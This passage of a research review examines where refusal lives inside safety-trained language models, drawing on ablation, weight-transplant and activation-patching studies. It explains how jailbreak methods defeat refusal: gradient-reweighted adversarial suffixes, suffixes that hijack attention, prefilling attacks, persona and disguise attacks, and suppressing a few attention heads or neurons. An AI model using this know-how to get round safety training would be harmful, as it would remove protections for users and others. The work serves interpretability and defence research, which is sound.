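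The top 50 neurons, selected using 16 harmful prompts, were mostly in layers 29 to 35. Setting their outputs to zero shrank the gap by 64%, while zeroing 50 random neurons from the same layers changed it by 0.2%. On 200 new harmful prompts, the selected neurons still accounted for 57% of the gap. Copying their activations from harmful prompts into six harmless ones made the model refuse all six.

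Liu and colleagues ran the ablated model on 520 harmful prompts from AdvBench, a standard test set, and the form of the reply changed on 80% of them. In 296 cases, a warning about the harm replaced a stock refusal. Asked for a hacking tutorial, the intact model wrote that it was unable to assist and that hacking is illegal and unethical. The ablated model skipped the refusal and began with the warning. Only three replies gave harmful help, and all three included disclaimers.

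These neurons therefore seem to affect how the model words a refusal more than whether it refuses. A model refuses if it withholds the harmful help, whether it opens with "I can't", a warning or a change of subject. To find out whether a component controls the refusal or only its wording, an experimenter has to remove the component and check whether the model then gives the harmful help. The top 50 neurons depended heavily on the word used to define the gap, which also suggests that they control wording. When the researchers substituted an entirely different refusal token, only 30% of the neurons stayed on the list.

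Two results complicate this reading. Another 96 replies were "unclear", and some of these opened with the title of an article or story on the requested theme and could have become harmful further on. In a smaller test on the original prompts, the same ablation turned 12 of 14 refusals into what the paper counts as compliance. That rate is hard to reconcile with 3 in 520, unless the smaller test, which generated only 60 tokens per reply, counted harm warnings as compliance. The effect varies between models. Removing 50 neurons shrank the gap by 39% in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B but had no effect in Gemma-2-9B.

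Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found a similar division when they compared safety refusals with refusals for lack of knowledge. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts, each containing one prompt to elicit each kind of refusal and an answerable version of both. In Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, they computed the average difference between refused and answered prompts at every layer, which gave a direction for each kind of refusal. The two directions were most alike between a quarter and halfway through the layers, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 means identical. The signal distinguishing the two kinds of refusal stayed near zero until the final layers. Under the logit lens, the shared direction favored words such as "sorry", while the safety side of the contrast favored "illegal" and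 "privacy".

Son and colleagues call this "commit-then-specify", because the model seems to commit to refusing before it specifies why. The late jump may partly reflect growth in vector length, since they did not normalize the difference vectors before measuring this signal. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-4B, such vectors grew about 700-fold from the first layer to the last. Probes also found some asymmetry between the two kinds of refusal from early layers on, so the model probably has some information about its reason for refusing well before the final layers.

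### Weights and neurons in the middle layers

Other methods point to earlier layers. *Localizing Safety Alignment* describes copying selected weights from a safety-trained model into a counterpart without that training. One pair was RealSafe-R1-7B and the 28-layer reasoning model it came from, and the other was two versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The harmful prompts were ones that the trained model refused and its counterpart answered. The researchers read every reply themselves and counted only explicit rejections on grounds of harm as refusals.

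On 100 such prompts, transplanting all of RealSafe's MLPs produced 61 refusals, while transplanting its attention modules produced 8. This comparison favors the MLPs, which hold several times as many weights. On at least 31 prompts, neither transplant made the model refuse, although the complete trained model refused them all. Some of those refusals probably need trained weights in both kinds of module. That would fit either a route through attention and then an MLP, or two parallel contributions that are each too weak alone.

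The evidence that layers 8 to 11 play a special role is weaker than it first appears. The researchers divided the MLPs into blocks of four layers and added them one at a time, choosing whichever block increased refusals most. They picked layers 8 to 11 first in all six combinations of model pair and prompt set, but in two of the six this block only tied with others on refusals. In one of those two, no single block produced any refusals, so the choice depended on other kinds of safe reply. On the 100-prompt set, layers 8 to 11 alone produced 13 refusals, and layers 20 to 23 produced 11. Transplanting the whole upper half of RealSafe, including attention, produced 44 refusals, compared with 24 for the lower half, which contains layers 8 to 11.

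Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tripwire*, mapped "safety neurons" by their activity instead of their weights. They recorded every MLP neuron on 200 harmful prompts, 200 ordinary prompts and 200 exam questions. They kept neurons that were significantly more active on the harmful prompts, after correcting for multiple tests, and discarded those also active on the exam questions. The 2,500 neurons that best separated harmful from ordinary prompts were most common in layers 12 to 16 of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and in layers 15 to 21 of Qwen2.5-7B.

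Zhao and colleagues tested these neurons by holding each at its average value for harmful prompts, whatever prompt the model received. The average success rate of four jailbreak methods against Llama-3.1-8B, as judged by an AI, fell from 33.1% to 0.3%. The model also refused 31.3% of harmless prompts, up from none. Activating the neurons is therefore enough to cause many refusals. The experiment does not show whether ordinary refusals need them, which would require switching them off. Zhao and colleagues compared their neurons with ones chosen by another method, not with random ones, so other sets of the same size might have a similar effect.

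Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026) report in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* that a single MLP neuron can gate refusal in each of seven models. In Qwen3-4B, that neuron is in layer 14. They searched only the first two thirds of the layers, so they could not have found Liu and colleagues' late neurons.

### Attention heads that refusal survives without

Removing a single attention head can have no visible effect on refusal. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, removed each of the 336 heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B in turn, and the refusal rate never fell. Because a faulty intervention would give the same result, Kwon confirmed that the removals changed the next-token logits. The model also kept refusing without the whole attention module in layer 12. In a check on the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-medium, only removing the input layer lowered refusals, and only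 partly. *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026) reports similar results for groups of heads. Zeroing up to 20 heads that seemed important for safety ended at most one refusal in each of three models, and zeroing 20 random heads ended none.

Kwon concludes that refusal is distributed and redundant, but notes that a compact mechanism could still exist among the MLP neurons, which the study did not test. The refusal rate is also a coarse measure. Suppose refusal leads by 10 logits and one head supplies 2 of them. Removing that head leaves a margin of 8, so the model still refuses every time and the head appears to do nothing. Kwon's result therefore does not conflict with Frank's evidence for gate heads, whose removal also left most refusals in place.

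There is also evidence that single heads matter. As *SafeSeek* (2026) describes, Zhou and colleagues scored each head $h$ by how much its removal lowers the probability of a refusal:

$$\mathrm{Ships}(h)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\max\big(0,\;P(\text{refusal}\mid x)-P(\text{refusal}\mid x,\ h\ \text{removed})\big)$$

The sum runs over $N$ harmful prompts. Zhou's group concluded that safety often depends on a small set of heads. Liu and colleagues report that in that work, removing one head from Llama-2 raised the attack success rate from 4% to 64%. This may be a real difference between models, since Llama-2 is older than Kwon's main model and came from a different developer.

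However, the score can mislead. It counts falls in refusal probability but treats rises as zero, so a head with purely random effects still gets a positive score. A head can also score highly because the model cannot write properly without it.

### Telling lost refusals from garbled text

When Kwon removed either the first attention module or all of them, the refusal phrases disappeared, but the replies became strings such as "silly silly noble glorious". With all attention removed, the model wrote the same string for every prompt.

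Common measures would record this as a complete loss of refusal. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses an AI judge and a rule that counts a reply as a successful jailbreak if it has at least ten characters and none of 30 refusal phrases, unless it is a provider block or an error message. The rule would therefore count gibberish of that length as a jailbreak. Safety classifiers are not always better. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that Meta's classifier, Llama Guard, often flagged nonsense as unsafe. The classifier from HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, was more accurate because its prompt includes an instruction to filter out irrelevant output.

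Scoring only the first token creates a different problem, because a refusal and a harmful reply can start with the same word. In an example from *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026), both begin with "I". The table compares a first-token score with the phrase list from *The Cost of Thinking* (2025), which includes "is illegal and unethical".

| Reply to a harmful request | First token | Phrase list | What the reply does |
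|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that" | Refusal | Refusal | Refuses |
| A warning that hacking "is illegal and unethical" | Refusal lost | Refusal | Refuses |
| "silly silly noble glorious" | Refusal lost | Refusal lost | Neither refuses nor helps |
| "I cannot fulfill your request", then the harmful content | Refusal | Refusal | Helps |

The second row shows the usual result of Liu and colleagues' ablation, so their 64% drop in the logit gap greatly overstates how much refusal was lost. Garbled replies affected some of their other tests. After they removed 1,000 neurons from Llama-3.2-3B, its replies to all 12 prompts it had previously refused counted as compliance, but roughly half of those replies were degraded.

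Garbled text can also make a defense look better than it is. Zhao and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the reply contained harmful content, so a broken reply counted as a success for the defense. Holding the neurons on for every prompt lowered Llama-3.1-8B's general quality score from 6.60 to 4.85 out of 10. Its many refusals of harmless prompts probably explain part of this drop, but damage to its other replies may also contribute.

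### Why the studies point to different places

A transplant locates differences between two sets of weights, while an ablation locates activity that affects a particular reply, and the two can be in different places. Suppose safety training changes an attention module in layer 5 so that it copies a signal of harm to the end of the prompt. An MLP neuron in layer 30, which training did not change, responds to that signal by making "I" more likely as the first word of the reply. Transplanting layer 5 would transfer the refusal and transplanting layer 30 would do nothing, but ablating the neuron in layer 30 would still remove the "I".

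Liu and colleagues found signs of this in Qwen2.5-7B. When they compared the base model with its chat version, all weight changes above their threshold were in the attention modules, and none involved the 50 neurons their method had identified. They suggest that training sends the refusal signal through existing neurons. This seems to conflict with the large effect of MLP weights in the transplants, but the models were trained differently, and many changes below the threshold can together have a large effect.

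The scoring method also affects which neurons are found. Liu and colleagues' formula counts only a neuron's direct effect on the opening tokens, so a neuron in layer 14 that works by activating later modules can get a low score even if the refusal depends on it. The method is therefore likely to find late neurons that affect wording. Zhao and colleagues' method selects neurons that respond to harmful prompts, whether or not they affect the output, which favors layers where the model has already recognized the harm.

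The choice of prompts also affects which neurons rank highest. When Liu and colleagues repeated their search with prompts about suicide, about two thirds of the top 50 neurons were the same, but the neuron that had ranked first for harmful requests in general fell below 500th place. Ablating the original 50 made the model's refusals firmer on 7 of 17 suicide prompts, perhaps because some of those neurons soften its phrasing.

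Redundancy is a particular problem when an experimenter removes heads one at a time. If two heads could each supply enough signal for a refusal, and one compensated when the other was removed, Kwon's test of 336 single heads would have missed both. Testing every pair would take 56,280 runs per prompt. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), which weakens heads in reasoning models, lists this kind of compensation, known as self-repair, as a limit on what ablation can achieve.

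### Few components do not mean a short path

In a hypothetical model, a single neuron in layer 30 produces every refusal, but it responds only to the result of a chain of 39 modules that works out what the request is for. Removing this neuron ends all refusals, although the path through it has a length of 40.

Suppose 300 heads in different layers of a model each attend directly to the word "bomb", and each adds 0.02 to the logit of "I", for a total of 6. Removing any one head leaves 5.98, and removing 20 leaves 5.6. The refusal seems to have no particular location, even though every path has a length of one.

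The proposed test of weakening every module would separate these cases. If modules were linear, reducing each one's output to 90% would cut the signal from the 40-module chain to about 1.5% of its original strength, while the 300 heads would keep 90% of theirs. Searching for a small set of components would tend to point to the wrong account in each case, because only the long chain has an obvious weak point. Liu and colleagues' 50 neurons therefore do not support the short-path account, and Kwon's failure to find an essential head does not support the long-path account.

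Liu and colleagues' "FFN/Skip ratio" (FFN is another name for the MLP) compares how strongly the last layer's MLP pushes along the refusal–compliance direction with how strongly the stream entering that layer already points along it. For safety in Qwen3-4B, the ratio is 0.57. They describe models with low ratios as carrying their safety behavior mainly through skip connections and attention. But the stream entering the last layer of a 36-layer model contains the output of 70 earlier modules, any of which may depend on others. A low ratio means that most of the signal was present before the last layer, whether it came from one module or a chain of 70, so the ratio does not measure path length.

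Another of their results bears on path length, but only for the part of the path from the neurons to the output. They predicted the effect of removing the 50 neurons by adding up each one's direct effect on the output. The predicted change along the refusal–compliance direction was $-38.5$, and the measured change was $-37.9$. This close match suggests that most of the neurons' influence goes straight to the output, because the two values could have differed widely if the neurons had worked mainly through later modules. In Llama-3.2-3B, the measured effect was 11% larger than predicted, so later modules probably contribute more there.

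Tests on pairs of neurons support this. In Qwen3-4B, among pairs of top neurons with effects large enough to measure, the effect of removing both differed from the sum of their separate effects by only about 2% on average. If one neuron had worked mainly by activating the other, removing both would have had much less effect than that sum. The late neurons appear to act in parallel, as Csordás and colleagues' results for late layers would suggest.

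No one has measured the path leading up to these neurons. A neuron in the MLP of layer 29 comes after 59 other modules. The path from a harmful word through this neuron could be as short as two modules, if one attention head brings the word to the last position, or as long as 60. An experimenter could narrow this range by skipping earlier modules, singly and in groups, and recording whether the 50 neurons still respond more to harmful prompts than to harmless ones. This test measures the neurons' activations directly, so it would not depend on a phrase list or on the first word of the model's refusal.

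## How attacks act on the routes to refusal

Some attacks on safety-trained models search automatically for text that makes the model comply with a harmful request. The search uses the gradient, which estimates how a small change to each part of the input would affect a score the attacker wants to lower. In a residual network, the gradient is a sum over paths, so an attacker can give short paths more weight than long ones. Doing so makes attacks on a language model more successful, but this is only tentative evidence that refusal depends on short paths. Measurements inside models under attack provide evidence about which stage of refusal fails.

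### Splitting the gradient between module and skip connection

Let $z_m$ be the residual stream entering module $m$. The module adds its output $R_m(z_m)$, so $z_{m+1} = z_m + R_m(z_m)$. A small change in $z_m$ has two effects on $z_{m+1}$, because the skip connection passes it on unchanged and the module also responds to it. If $L$ is the attacker's score, or loss, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_m} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{m+1}} + \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{m+1}}\,J_m$$

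where the matrix $J_m$ describes how the module's output responds to small changes in its input. The first term on the right is the gradient from the skip connection, and the other is the gradient from the module.

Repeating this step for three modules gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_1} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_4}\,(I+J_3)(I+J_2)(I+J_1)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The brackets open into one term for each of the eight paths, as in the unraveled view of Veit and colleagues.

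Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Skip Connections Matter*, multiply every module term by a factor $g$ between 0 and 1. Each bracket becomes $(I+gJ_m)$, so a path through $k$ modules gets the weight $g^k$. In a 64-module network where all paths otherwise counted equally, $g = 0.5$ would reduce the mean path length from 32 modules to about 21. Nearly all the weight would then lie on paths of 14 to 29 modules, which are still not short. If each module already passed on only a quarter of the gradient, the same factor would reduce the mean from about 13 modules to 7.

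The factor applies only to the backward pass, so the reweighting changes which inputs the attacker tries but not how the model processes them. A different experiment, weakening every module in the forward pass, would separate the short-path and long-path accounts.

Wu and colleagues used one image classifier's gradient to make small changes to photographs, then checked whether the changed photographs also fooled a different classifier. In one test with an 18-layer residual network, leaving out the gradient through the last two modules raised the success rate against a VGG network from 52.5% to 62.1%. With a 201-layer DenseNet as the source, reweighting the gradient raised the success rate against Inception V3 from 36.0% to 65.5%.

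Gradients along the source network's shorter paths seem more likely to produce changes that affect many networks in the same way, which would explain the gain against VGG. Short paths in VGG itself cannot explain it, since VGG has only one path.

Wang, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"*, extended the method to transformers. The gradient through each transformer layer includes a term that passes through both modules, weighted by $g^2$, a term for each module alone, weighted by $g$, and a term that skips both. With a vision transformer as the source, reweighting these terms raised the attack success rate against one VGG network from 16.3% to 21.0%. But attacks that use only the gradient from the skip connections do worse, because that gradient contains very little information about the input.

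### Two measurements in Llama-2-7B-Chat

Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs*, applied this reweighting to a safety-trained language model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, and raised the success rate of an existing attack. They then made two measurements to find out why.

Li and colleagues first compared the skip gradient and the module gradient at each of the model's 64 modules, averaging over 100 attacks in progress. At most modules the two had a negative cosine similarity, so a change that lowered the loss through the skip connection tended to raise it through the module. They infer that the two gradients partly cancel and that shrinking one lets the attacker make better use of the other.

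The gradients through a module and its skip connection can have opposite signs for reasons unrelated to refusal. Suppose a module erases 30% of the residual stream's component along some direction. A change along that direction passes through the skip connection at full strength, while the module contributes $-30\%$ of it, so the two gradients have opposite signs. Csordás and colleagues found signs of such erasure in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B. To connect this opposition with refusal, one would have to find that it is weaker on requests the model normally answers.

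The other measurement used activation patching. Li and colleagues ran an adversarial prompt with one of its tokens changed at random and saved the values of each block's skip connection and module output. They then reran the original prompt, substituting one saved value at a time, and recorded how much the loss rose. Patching the skip connection raised the loss much more than patching the module output, and the researchers conclude that adversarial information travels mainly along the skip connections.

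This does not imply short paths, for the same reason that Liu and colleagues' FFN/Skip ratio does not measure path length. Suppose each of the first 40 modules writes one unit of relevant signal. At module 40, patching the skip branch would change 39 units and patching the module would change one, whether the earlier modules worked independently or in a chain.

The comparison is more informative only near the input. At the first module, the skip connection carries only the embedding, so a large effect there would show that the signal can bypass that module, though it could still pass through all the other 63. An experimenter could learn more by patching the skip branch while holding every later module at its original output. Any effect that remained would have gone straight to the model's output. Letting the later modules recompute their outputs, a few at a time, would then show how much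 of the rest of the effect depended on them.

### Other reasons why reweighting helps

The loss in these attacks is the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens of an affirmative opening, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to each token. It measures how unlikely that opening is, not refusal itself, so the paths that lower it most may not be the paths that carry refusal. On the long-path account, short paths carry the model's general tendency to comply, so a search that favors short paths should be good at producing an affirmative opening. The long-path account therefore predicts the same gain from such a search as the short-path account does.

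A model can begin with an affirmative opening without going on to give harmful help. With the ordinary gradient, the attack made the model produce the exact target opening for 54% of 100 harmful requests, but a separate classifier counted only 38% as successful attacks. With the reweighted gradient, the figures were 72% and 62%.

Li and colleagues start from a more general problem with gradients in text. An attacker can change a pixel slightly but can only swap one token for another, which is a large jump. The gradient predicts the effect of this jump as if the loss changed at a constant rate. The prediction is probably worst along long paths, where each module adds error to the errors passed on from earlier modules.

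A small example shows how reweighting could help for this reason alone. Suppose that replacing a certain token lowers the loss by 1 through a short path. Through a long path, the loss initially rises at a rate of 3, but the effect soon levels off at a total of 0.2. The gradient predicts that the loss will rise by 2, but it actually falls by 0.8. Multiplying the long-path term by 0.1 gives a predicted fall of 0.7, close to the actual change. The more accurate estimate helps the attacker find a better token, whichever path normally carries refusal.

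This would also explain why the attack never succeeded when Li and colleagues shrank the gradient from the skip connections instead. In a 64-module network with otherwise equal paths, halving every skip term would raise the mean path length from 32 modules to about 43, and so give more weight to the least reliable estimates.

*SABER* (Joshi, Nandi and Chakraborty, 2025) weakened refusal in four chat models by adding a connection from one layer to a later one. If refusal runs through a long path, a route around the intermediate modules should help the model bypass it, so this result favors the long-path account. But *SABER* also made a second change that can weaken refusal by itself, and the added signal may have overpowered a refusal signal that had passed through only a few modules.

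### Suffixes that draw attention away from the request

The best-studied attacks of this kind add an adversarial suffix, a short and usually unreadable string, after the harmful request. Arditi and colleagues tested one such suffix on Qwen 1.8B Chat with 128 harmful instructions. They measured the similarity between the residual stream at the last position of the prompt and the refusal direction. The similarity was high for the plain instructions and stayed high when they added a random suffix of the same length. The adversarial suffix reduced it to about the level of harmless instructions.

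The eight attention heads that write most strongly along the refusal direction normally attend to the instruction. When the adversarial suffix was present, they attended to the suffix instead and wrote much less along the refusal direction.

Every route to refusal needs at least one attention module, so a suffix that draws attention away from the request interferes with both short and long routes. The shift itself could have a short or a long cause. A head might attend to the suffix tokens directly because of their embeddings, or only after many earlier modules have processed them.

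Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied more than a thousand suffixes, mainly in Gemma-2-2B-IT. In 1,000 successful attacks, they blocked attention to the suffix from different groups of later tokens. Blocking it from the formatting tokens just before the reply made almost all the attacks fail, while blocking it from the other groups did so only occasionally. For most suffixes, blocking it from the formatting tokens stopped over 60% of attacks even when the researchers forced the reply to open affirmatively, so the suffix does more than produce that opening.

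The reverse experiment also worked. In 300 pairs of failed and successful attacks on the same request, Ben-Tov and colleagues copied the attention outputs at the formatting tokens from the successful attack into the failed one. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded. The researchers call this mechanism "shallow" because of its token position, close to the start of the reply. But they cut and patched attention at every layer at once, so the computational path could be almost any length.

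They also measured how much each part of the prompt contributes to what attention writes at the last position. Let $Y$ be the total attention output there in a given layer, and $Y_i$ the part that comes from token $i$. The score for a group of tokens $T$ is

$$D_T = \frac{\big\langle \sum_{i\in T} Y_i,\; Y\big\rangle}{\lVert Y\rVert^2}$$

and the scores of all tokens add up to 1. In one example, the contribution of the harmful instruction faded from about layer 7 onward, and the suffix dominated after layer 15. Averaged over the upper half of the layers, adversarial suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as other kinds of suffix, including handwritten jailbreaks. Suffixes that worked on many different requests tended to score highest.

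In Tan's experiments with the older Gemma 2B IT, the information that a request was harmful moved to the last position between about layers 6 and 12. If Gemma-2-2B-IT is similar, the instruction loses its influence in the same layers where the last position would normally receive this information. Even when the suffix has a high score, the vectors it passes on may include some of the request's content, because suffix tokens come after the request and can attend to it. The model goes on to answer the request, so it must get that content from somewhere.

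The suffix probably adds a signal as well as blocking one. *From Stories to Features* (2026) compared the features active just before the reply with and without an optimized suffix. In Qwen3-8B, one of the three largest changes was in a feature for fulfilling requests written in cipher. The suffix may therefore lead the model to treat the prompt as a coded request that it should answer. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) found that jailbreak prompts changed attention patterns in specific places rather than throughout the model, which would be consistent with such a specific effect.

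### Whether the model still recognizes harm

If an attack removes the refusal signal but leaves the model's recognition of harm intact, it must act between recognition and refusal, or on a separate route to refusal. The two signals are distinct enough for this to be possible. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports a harmfulness direction separate from the refusal direction. Steering along the harmfulness direction could make a model interpret harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing the model's judgment of harm. Arditi and colleagues found that their adversarial suffix greatly weakened the refusal direction, and they cite earlier work by Zou and colleagues in which such suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness.

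Other attacks do affect the recognition of harm. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the harmfulness and refusal signals in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B under three kinds of attack. In Llama, the directions of the two signals are most alike around layer 12 and nearly at right angles in the late layers. The table gives the results for successful attacks at layer 27 of Llama's 32 layers.

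| Kind of attack | Harm signal before the reply | Refusal signal before the reply | Signals during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving the model a persona | Active | Suppressed | Both strong |
| Rewriting the request | Suppressed | Active | Both strong |
| Disguising the request as code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Both moderate |

Only the persona attack fits the simple picture of a model that recognizes harm but fails to refuse. The rewriting attack suppressed the harm signal, but a refusal signal remained, which should not happen if the model derives refusal from the harm signal alone. The refusal signal may have a second source that does not depend on this harmfulness direction, which would mean parallel routes. The remaining signal did not make the model refuse, perhaps because it was weaker than usual or because later modules overrode it.

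The harm signal returned during the reply under all three attacks. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognizes harmful content as it writes it, but too late to change its reply. They found the directions for this stage by comparing the model's internal states during different kinds of reply, including harmful and harmless ones. These directions may partly reflect the words already written, so a strong signal does not show that the model has judged the request to be harmful.

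Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, looked for attention heads whose activity changes under attack. From about 10,000 attack samples, they obtained 378 pairs for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 176 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct in which the model refused the plain request but answered it under attack. About 20 heads in each model contributed to the refusal signal on plain harmful requests but lost much of this activity under attack. More than 60% of these heads were in layers 0 to 3. Another 17 to 19 heads, mostly in layers 5 to 12, became more active under attack.

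Suppressing eight of the early heads on plain harmful requests raised the rate of harmful answers from about zero to 95.0% in Llama-3 and 81.6% in Llama-2. Suppressing around 20 random heads produced rates of only 4.0% and 10.2%, respectively. Yin and colleagues add that real attacks may also work in other ways.

A head in layer 3 comes after six modules, so the route up to and including that head is at most seven modules long. Another 57 modules lie between it and the output, and refusal could depend on any number of them.

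To choose what to suppress, the researchers traced the refusal direction backward from layer 12 or 14 through attention at every layer, leaving out the MLPs and skip connections. For a head in layer 2 of Llama-3, this follows chains of 11 attention modules. Once the altered output is in the residual stream, however, it can also travel along skip connections and through MLPs. The experiment does not separate these routes, so the intervention's success does not show that refusal depends on a long path.

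The evidence that harm recognition survived is weaker than the evidence about the early heads. Yin and colleagues measured the average size of the refusal-related activity in the middle layers, ignoring its sign, so a head that pushed against refusal counted as much as one that pushed toward it. Even by this measure, attacks reduced the activity by 44% in Llama-2 and 28% in Llama-3. The heads that became more active were also responding mainly to the text of the attack, which raised their activity and lowered that of the early heads. The words of the original request had much the same effect on both groups. The heads that became more active may therefore detect that a prompt looks like an attack rather than preserve information about whether the request is harmful.

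Some information about harm remains in the model during an attack, since a detector that reads a wider set of internal signals performed well on attack prompts. On one benchmark, it scored 0.976 for Gemma-2B on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.270 for a detector based on whether the model refused. The information is therefore readable, but the model's own route to refusal may not use it.

In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied an attack that leads a model to continue a text when it should reply to a request. They found attention heads that hinder the attack ("safety heads") and others that help it ("continuation heads"). In Llama-2-7B-Chat, amplifying three safety heads cut the attack's success rate on AdvBench from 16.0% to 4.4%, and amplifying three continuation heads raised it to 64.2%. These rates are based on replies of at most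 32 tokens, so they mostly reflect how the replies began.

The influential heads in Llama-2 were mainly in layers 15 to 17 and 25 to 27, much later than the heads Yin and colleagues found in the same model. The results don't necessarily conflict, because Yin's group classified heads only up to layer 14 and used different attacks.

Deng and colleagues also tested what the safety heads do by asking each model to judge whether requests were harmful. They reversed the usual replies, so that acceptance meant "harmful" and refusal meant "harmless". In Llama-2, switching off the safety heads lowered the share of harmful requests that the model identified from 89.0% to 51.5%. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, switching them off left the share at 97.1%, but amplifying them lowered it to 44.6%. A stronger tendency to refuse would have this effect, because refusal meant "harmless".

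The safety heads thus seem to help Llama-2 recognize harm and help Qwen2.5 refuse. An attack that weakens such heads could interrupt the route to refusal early in one model and late in another, even if its effect on the output looked the same.

### Replies that open with compliance

In an attack known as prefilling, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply and does not need to change the prompt. Kwon studied prefilling in several small models and one with 14 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, it lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% to 3%.

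This attack cannot change the model's harm signal at the end of the prompt, because the forced words come later and each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Kwon therefore tested whether the requests the model complied with had a weaker harm signal to begin with. A probe trained to detect harm gave average scores of 0.975 to requests the model answered under attack, 0.966 to harmful requests it refused without the attack, and 0.055 to harmless requests. Under a weaker version of the attack, the model still refused 41 of 70 requests, and a stronger harm signal made refusal somewhat more likely. The harm signal still seems to influence the reply, but a strongly affirmative opening outweighs it.

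This signal also reflects more than alarming words. Without the attack, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused every harmful request in a test of 240. Half of the requests contained none of the words on Kwon's list of triggers, and the probe scored both halves at 0.98. SmolLM2, which refuses less often, refused 66% of the harmful requests with trigger words and 59% of those without. These results are evidence against the simplest short-path mechanism, a list of dangerous words connected to a stock phrase, although a model could rely on words missing from Kwon's list.

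To find where the attack takes effect, Kwon added the harm direction back to the residual stream at different positions in the reply. Adding it over the first half of a short window, which included the forced opening, restored refusal to 42%, about the same as adding it over the whole window. Adding it over the second half restored only 6%, even at double strength. At a fixed strength, the harm direction restored refusal for 48% of requests. Random directions restored it for 14% on average, ranging from 0% to 60%, so some of the effect came from disturbing the model.

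Kwon obtained a cleaner result by adding the average difference between the model's internal states when it refuses and when it complies under attack. Doing this over the first half of the reply restored refusal to 74% on new requests, while a random vector of the same size restored none. The modules above the intervention can therefore still turn a refusal state into a refusal during the attack, but this result does not show how many of them take part.

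The forced opening continues to suppress refusal after the reply has begun. When Kwon blocked the reply's early tokens from attending to the opening, refusal rose from 3% to 24%, whereas refusal was 1% when the same amount of attention was removed from other parts of the prompt. Blocking later tokens from attending to the opening had almost no effect.

The same cut in the base version of the model, which has had no safety training, lowered the rate of harmful content from 64% to 25%. The rate stayed at 64% in the matched comparison, and a 7-billion-parameter base model gave similar results. The attack therefore seems to rely mostly on language models' general tendency to continue a text the way it began. When that influence is removed, safety training often leads the chat model to refuse, a behavior the base model lacks.

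Kwon also tested one route by changing what the MLPs contributed early in the reply while holding everything else at its values under attack. Removing the forced opening's influence from this route lowered the probability of compliance by 21 percentage points in the chat model and 25 in the base model, compared with 7 and 5 for matched controls. The probability of refusal in the chat model rose by only about 0.3 points. Because the rest of the network was held fixed, this experiment comes closer than the others to measuring a path, but the path it isolates carries compliance rather than refusal.

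## What safety training changes inside the network

Safety training starts from a base model that can already follow requests and continue text in many styles. There is a simple argument that this training should put refusal on short paths. Training changes weights by following the gradient, and in a residual network most of the gradient may flow along paths that pass through few modules. Safety training is also brief and changes the weights very little, so it should adjust existing paths rather than build a long new one, which would take coordinated changes to many modules.

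The argument is plausible, but its evidence about gradients comes mainly from image networks trained from scratch. An existing route that training adjusts may also be long.

### What the gradient favors

Veit and colleagues found that short paths carried nearly all the gradient in one image network. *Wider or Deeper* (2016) repeated their measurement on other image networks. In three standard residual networks with 101 to 152 layers, gradients were much smaller along long paths than along short ones. In the paper's own design, gradients differed less across path lengths, so the bias toward short paths depends on the design even among image networks.

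*Accelerated Training through Iterative Gradient Propagation Along the Residual Path* (Fagnou, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to language models. Their algorithm first computes the gradient that travels only along skip connections, then adds paths through one module, then two, and so on. After $k$ rounds, the estimate covers every path through at most $k$ modules. In an image network with 54 modules, training with $k = 4$ worked as well as ordinary training. They also report good results from small values of $k$ for two language models with 24 modules each, a small GPT-2 and the older RoBERTa, which they fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

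On GPT-2, however, the plain version of the algorithm diverged. Fagnou and colleagues think this is because the modules learn to cancel part of what the skip connections carry. If each of 24 modules erased 20% of the stream, the whole network would pass on $0.8^{24}$, or about 0.5%, of the gradient. Paths of length zero, one, two, three and four would contribute 1, −4.8, 11.0, −16.2 and 17.0, so an estimate that stopped after a few terms would be far from the true value. To make the algorithm work, they counted 20% of each skip connection in GPT-2, and 80% in RoBERTa, as part of the module. This shrinks the contribution of the skip connections, so the results do not show that short paths carry most of the gradient in an unaltered transformer. Li and colleagues found that the skip and module gradients in Llama-2-7B-Chat mostly opposed each other, which suggests that larger models have the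 same kind of cancellation.

Any bias toward short paths is probably weaker by the time safety training begins than it was at the start of training. In Fagnou and colleagues' experiments, longer paths slowly gained a larger share of the gradient, though the shift was smallest in the transformer. *Context Staircase* (2026) splits the gradient that reaches a transformer's token embeddings into direct, attention and MLP paths, and predicts that the MLP paths contribute more complex information as training proceeds.

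Even a gradient that flowed only along short paths could attach refusal to a long chain. For a weight matrix $W$ in some module, the gradient at one token position is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \delta\, z^{\top}$$

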